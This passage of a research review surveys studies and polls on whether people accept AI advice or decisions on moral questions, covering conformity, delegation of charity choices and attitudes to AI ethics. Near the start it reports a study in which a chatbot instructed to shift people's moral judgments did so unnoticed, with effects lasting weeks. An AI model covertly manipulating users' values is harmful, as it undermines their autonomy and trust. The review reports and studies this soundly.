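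The AI that gave reasons had more influence than the one that did not (Cohen's d = 0.80), and about as much as the human group. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what participants wrote privately, compared with under 3% in either AI group. People seem to have agreed with the humans partly for show, and to have felt little need to do so with an AI.

Interviews may help reconcile this with Study 3. Some participants who heard the AI's strange answers without reasons thought its training was incomplete. Reasons may matter most when advice would otherwise look like a malfunction, which fits the idea that people check for obvious faults. But this study is weak evidence. Each group had only about 40 people, and the paper describes its conformity score inconsistently, in one place as the share of answers that matched the AI's and in another as closeness to the answers of people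 who had heard no advice.

None of these experiments tested whether the influence lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that it can. In that study, 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments, and other scenarios with a control chatbot. Their judgments became stricter or more lenient only after the persuasive conversations, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The participants did not notice the persuasive intent. However, the sample is small, and the chatbot was instructed to change people's minds rather than to answer requests for advice.

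### Handing over a real decision

People who take advice from an AI still make the decision themselves, whereas delegating means letting the AI decide. Hüholt and Szech tested delegation with a choice between two real donations. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation for a mosquito net to protect one child. Participants could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, which would provide vitamin A for seven children. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten.

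Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to an AI and half could delegate it to another participant. Anyone who delegated would never learn the outcome. In the first experiment, with 800 mostly student participants in Germany, 17% of those offered an AI delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. Among 4,843 people in larger German and US samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

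In another version of the larger experiment, no money would be paid, and even people who kept the decision would not have to choose a charity. The preference for AI was much stronger when the donation was real.

| Experiment | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly students, real donation | 17% | 6.75% |
| German and US samples, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| German and US samples, hypothetical | 25.9% | 20.7% |

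People might have avoided the human delegate because they did not want to burden a stranger. Hüholt and Szech checked this with another 592 people in the United States, telling some of them that the other participant had already decided and would not have to do anything. The reassurance made almost no difference, as delegation to a person was 11.6% with it and 11% without it. Delegation to an AI was 18.6%.

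Hüholt and Szech explain the preference for AI partly by responsibility shifting, which means handing over a decision to feel less responsible for it. Delegators rated their responsibility about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who kept the decision, and the difference was about 0.24 points larger if the delegate was an AI. People who found the choice very difficult were more than twice as likely to delegate as those who found it very easy (41.0% vs. 16.8%). These are correlations, so people who feel less responsible to begin with may be more willing to delegate.

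The reasons delegators gave in the first experiment do not obviously support this explanation. Of those who chose the AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision and only 19% that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among the 27 or so people who delegated to a human, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second.

Hüholt and Szech suspect that "the AI will decide better" is often a convenient belief. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked, so they could assume it would decide well. But the researchers had trained it on the choices of participants who made the decision themselves, so it imitated the same kind of people as the human delegate.

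The larger experiment tested for self-serving beliefs by asking all participants to rate AI's ability to make moral decisions. Among people who could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Ratings of AI's capacity to feel followed a similar pattern. This complicates the theory that people reject AI deciders because they think AI has little capacity to feel, since that belief may depend partly on whether they want to use the AI.

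The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so the conditions probably caused the difference. But the difference is small (d = 0.17), and something other than self-deception could explain it. Some participants in the real-donation condition may have inferred that the AI was competent because the researchers seemed willing to let it direct actual money.

The result shows a relative preference, not general enthusiasm for letting AI decide. Even with a real donation, about 70% of people who could delegate to an AI kept the decision. The human alternative was a random fellow participant with no more expertise than the person choosing, whereas the human in Bigman and Gray's scenarios was a doctor or a military officer. The donation experiments don't show that people would pass over a doctor for an AI. Choosing between charities also risks much less blame than ordering a missile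 strike.

### Enforcing rules that others have set

People may find it easier to give an AI a moral task when someone else has already settled the rules. The five studies by Nyilasy and colleagues mostly measured what people said they would buy, so they are evidence about attitudes more than behaviour. In the first, people were somewhat more willing to buy athletic shoes when an AI rather than an executive checked that the company's manufacturing was ethical (4.88 versus 4.53 on a seven-point scale). The text participants read pointed out the financial temptation to cut corners, which made the executive easy to distrust.

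In the third study, people suspected the AI of ulterior motives less than the human executive (3.02 versus 4.36 out of 7), which is consistent with Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation of the AI's advantage. In a more direct test, the researchers told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit ahead of ethics. They expected this to remove the AI's advantage, but purchase intentions fell sharply for both and the gap between them hardly changed.

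The last study compared enforcing rules with making them. It asked 302 people whether an AI or a named human would produce more ethical results at a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. On average, people slightly favoured the human for applying existing standards and clearly favoured the human for deciding what the standards should be. The average scores were 46.9 and 34.5, on a scale where 0 fully favoured the human and 100 fully favoured the AI. Asked to explain, 35% of those considering the enforcement job mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, while 52% of those considering the rule-making job said that moral decisions need a human.

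## Is the aversion fading, and do people take moral questions to chatbots?

People's aversion to AI has shrunk across experiments of all kinds, but there is little evidence that they have become more willing to let it make moral decisions. Most Americans say they have little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. Between a tenth and a quarter of American adults say they use AI for personal advice, depending on how pollsters word the question, but few polls ask whether people consult chatbots about right and wrong.

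### The trend in experiments

The broadest evidence comes from consumer research. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants. The average Cohen's d was −0.21 (negative values mean aversion to AI), which is small by convention and smaller than any gap in the 2018 studies.

The aversion weakened over the years. The change was clearest in judgments of AI's competence or performance, where the most recent studies found almost no aversion. The aversion was also weaker in more realistic studies, and the preference for an AI delegate was stronger when donations were real. Both findings are reasons for caution about the 2018 results, which came from short imaginary scenarios.

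A decline across studies does not prove that anyone has changed their mind, because researchers twenty years ago asked about different machines doing different jobs. Zehnle and colleagues found more resistance to robots than to AI assistants or plain algorithms, so average resistance could fall simply because researchers now study more chatbots and fewer robots. Repeating the 2018 studies word for word would be a better test of whether attitudes have changed. Zehnle and colleagues invite other researchers to add new effects to their dataset, so it can at least include newer systems.

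A general decline in aversion need not extend to moral decisions. Zehnle and colleagues found stronger resistance in transport and public safety than in business and management, and most of Bigman and Gray's scenarios (driving, parole, missile strikes) belong to the more resistant areas. But this comparison doesn't separate moral from non-moral tasks, because management includes moral decisions such as whom to lay off, and transport includes many non-moral ones such as setting timetables.

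People's fading doubts about AI's competence may also matter less for moral decisions than for other decisions. In Bigman and Gray's ratings of a single decider, a higher success rate did not make the machine significantly more acceptable.

### Capability and personal treatment

In a second meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) try to explain which tasks people will leave to AI. They propose that people consider whether AI is more capable than humans at a task and whether the task calls for personal treatment. They expect people to prefer AI if it seems more capable and the task needs no personal treatment, and to prefer a human otherwise.

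According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales, which is impersonal. They are reluctant to rely on it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, although it does both at least as well as people, because they want someone to consider their individual case.

To test the idea, the researchers collected more than 160 studies and had coders rate each decision context for AI's capability and the need for personal treatment. The table shows the average preference in two checks on their main analysis. One splits the contexts at the median ratings, and the other excludes eight extreme results. Positive numbers mean people preferred AI.

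| Type of task | d, median split | d, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI capable, little need for personal treatment | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| AI capable, personal treatment needed | −0.36 | −0.43 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment needed | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| AI less capable, little need for personal treatment | −0.70 | −0.47 |

The pattern fits the theory in both versions, though results varied a lot within each group. The ratings also came from coders, not the original experiments' participants, who may have seen the tasks differently.

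The theory mostly predicts aversion to AI in moral dilemmas. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home will probably want an adviser who understands this parent and this family. If so, better models will not be enough to end the aversion, because people who come to think AI reasons well about ethics could still object that it treats them as just another case. The theory predicts much less resistance to using AI to check a company's suppliers against fixed rules, which is roughly what Nyilasy and colleagues found. It is also consistent with the donation experiments, where the choice did not involve the participants' own circumstances and many people who delegated it expected the AI to decide better.

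The theory also implies that people can see the same decision differently depending on whose case it is. MIT Sloan's article describes a recruiter who sees screening CVs as impersonal and an applicant who sees it as very personal. A hospital administrator and a patient's mother might differ in the same way about an AI that allocates operations. On this theory, people would probably be more averse to an AI deciding about their own child than about the stranger's child in the 2018 surgery scenario.

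Emotion by itself seems to matter little to people's aversion to AI once perceived capability is taken into account. Qin and colleagues checked whether emotion could explain resistance to AI in moral matters by having 13 coders rate how far each context involved emotions. Where AI seemed capable, people showed no aversion even in emotional contexts (d = 0.18, not reliably different from zero). Where it seemed less capable, the aversion was about as strong in unemotional contexts (−0.53) as in emotional ones (−0.50). This is some evidence against the idea that people reject machines mainly because machines cannot feel, although a context can involve emotions without requiring the decision-maker to feel anything.

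Applying these findings to moral decisions takes some guesswork. Qin and colleagues tested 13 other characteristics of the studies and samples, including the year of publication and whether the AI was a robot, but not whether the decision was a moral one. Their analysis includes Bigman and Gray's paper and a few others on moral dilemmas. The latest articles they list are from 2022, so the analysis provides little evidence about chatbots that can discuss a person's situation at length. Such a chatbot may not seem impersonal if it asks about the parent and the family.

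### Does familiarity breed acceptance?

In 2018, Kramer and colleagues predicted that people might come to accept computers in important roles simply by seeing more of them there. In one of their surveys, people who had heard more about computers making a particular kind of decision viewed this use of computers more favourably in 16 of 18 scenarios. When the researchers repeated the survey with about 100 other people, they found this link in only seven.

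Their last experiment suggests that exposure works mainly because people assume that a machine already in use must be successful. They asked 154 people to imagine learning from a trusted authority that computers already coordinate kidney exchanges. Opinion moved 0.78 points towards computers. But if the text added that nobody yet had enough data to say whether computers did better than humans, opinion moved 0.29 points towards humans.

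Since then, people's exposure to AI has grown enormously, but their general attitudes to it have not become uniformly more positive. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. Those under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% versus 28%), yet adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society and to harm them personally. The questions about harm concern AI's overall effects, and a person can fear for their job while trusting a chatbot's advice, but the results show that greater use of AI does not always go with greater approval of it.

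Frequent users are more willing to let AI act for them. In a June 2026 survey by the polling firm YouGov, 52% of people who used AI at least daily would definitely or probably let it negotiate a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 8% of those who never used it. Using AI may build trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it, and a single survey cannot separate these effects.

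### Asking for personal advice

Polls cover three things that are easily confused: asking AI for personal advice, asking it about right and wrong, and letting it decide. Pollsters know the most about personal advice.

Forty-nine percent of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), conducted in February. Among these users, 86% use them to search for information, 42% to get medical advice, and 20% (10% of all adults) for emotional support or advice.

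A May 2026 survey focused on people who use AI for emotional or social purposes, an estimated 27% of US adults. Rainie and Husser (2026) report the results for Elon University in *The Rise of AI Companions*. Washington Post staff helped write the questionnaire. Two-thirds of the group had used AI for entertainment in the past six months, and only 9% for romantic chat. 45% described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or calculator.

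Of this group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people. The group makes up about 27% of American adults, so this is roughly 14% of all adults. The true share could be higher, because the survey did not ask the other 73% this question, and some of them may occasionally seek such advice. It could also be a little lower, because the sample included only internet users.

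Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an April poll by YouGov (2026), 25% of people said they had ever used AI to get advice on a personal matter, another 19% said they would consider it, and 50% said they would not.

| What people said they use AI for | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Advice on a personal matter, ever (YouGov) | 25% |
| Advice on difficult situations with other people (Rainie and Husser, converted) | 14% |
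| Personal advice in the past six months (Rainie and Husser, converted) | 10% |
| Emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center) | 10% |

None of these figures measures how many people ask chatbots for moral advice. Someone who asks about a difficult situation with a colleague may want to know whether to report him, or only how to phrase an email, and a personal matter may be as minor as a haircut. Some of the advice must be moral, since people often want advice about quarrels and broken promises.

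Most people who use AI in this way would still rather talk with friends or family. Asked whom they would rather have a conversation with, 59% of Rainie and Husser's group chose friends or family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both similarly. The experiments on moral advice did not include this comparison, but the survey question was about conversation in general, not moral advice. Some people may prefer AI for things they would be ashamed to tell a friend. In the same survey, 39% said they tell AI things they would not tell other people.

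### Asking about right and wrong

Few polls ask people directly whether they take moral dilemmas to a chatbot. The closest question in Rainie and Husser's survey is whether people have ever used AI to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. In the 27% group, 26% had, which works out to about 7% of all adults. That could include people asking whether it is wrong to eat meat, but also people asking what Buddhists believe about rebirth.

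Rainie and Husser also asked whether AI "makes moral judgments about right and wrong". In the group, 42% agreed, 28% disagreed, and most of the rest were neutral. Among daily users, 58% agreed, compared with 18% of those who used AI only a few times a year. The statement is ambiguous, since someone might agree because they think AI can tell right from wrong or because a chatbot once lectured them. The answers also don't show whether people want such judgments or act on them.

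Sixty percent of the same people agreed that AI can think and reason, but only 36% agreed that it cares about their well-being. The gap resembles the usual split between agency and experience in how people perceive AI's mind, even though this group goes to AI for emotional or social reasons. And 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person, which suggests that many do not find it impersonal, although Qin and colleagues' theory would predict that they do.

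Religious polls come closer to measuring views on guidance. *AI Preachers and Teachers?*, a 2024 article in Christianity Today, reports an American Bible Society study in which 58% of people did not think AI would "aid in moral reasoning" and 68% did not think it could help with their spiritual practices.

In later polls, a sizeable minority rated AI's spiritual advice as trustworthy as a pastor's. Christianity Daily reports that 30% of 1,514 US adults agreed with this in a November 2025 poll. Practicing Christians agreed more often (34%) than non-Christians (27%). A 2026 report by Barna, a firm that studies religion in America, puts the share at one in three overall and 44% among millennials. These answers may reflect views of pastors as much as views of AI, since someone who trusts neither can also agree that they are equally trustworthy.

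Barna found that about a third of practicing Christians had turned to AI in the past month for spiritual guidance or Bible-related questions. Looking up a verse counts toward that figure, though, and faith ranked well below everyday tasks among uses of AI. Some people clearly do seek moral guidance. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) describes millions of people using chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even deities, sometimes to confess their moral failings.

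All these surveys are American, and all rely on people's memory and their idea of what counts as advice. Logs of real conversations would remove the reliance on memory, but whoever sorted them would still have to decide whether, for example, a message about a sister's wedding was a moral question.

### Letting AI decide

Most Americans are wary when asked about AI making ethical decisions. In a YouGov poll that ended on April 2, 2026, 5% said they trusted AI a great deal to make such decisions and 18% a fair amount, while 28% said not much and 36% not at all. Somewhat more people trusted AI at least a fair amount to make unbiased decisions (32%) than ethical ones (23%).

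In YouGov's June survey, 57% of Americans said they definitely would not let AI choose military targets and fire weapons without human review or oversight. The same share definitely would not let it drive them and their family on the highway, and 65% ruled out letting it fly a passenger plane they were on. If people objected mainly to AI making moral decisions, one would expect more of them to refuse the weapons than the drive. They may instead be refusing because they fear an accident.

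But danger cannot be the whole explanation. In the same survey, 55% definitely would not let AI decide whether they got a job they had applied for, and 61% of workers would not let it decide whether they or a coworker lost one. These decisions don't put lives at risk, but they affect someone's livelihood and involve judging what that person deserves. Among parents, 58% definitely would not let AI decide on their child's medical treatment, which is close to the surgery scenario from 2018. People were most willing to let AI haggle over a major purchase and answer their calls and messages, at 28% each.

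These answers do not show algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the survey included no human alternative. Many people would refuse to let a stranger choose their child's treatment, too. Asking about AI with no human oversight also leaves out the arrangement people liked best in 2018, in which a doctor decides after hearing the machine's recommendation.

People can resist AI advice too. In YouGov's April survey on AI use, 73% of Americans said publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how people vote, and 8% said they should. Opinion on investment advice was much more evenly split, with 39% for allowing it and 34% against. Voting raises worries about manipulation that a private dilemma does not, so the result may not apply to someone asking whether to forgive a friend. Still, many people who might welcome a chatbot's advice on some matters want it banned on others.
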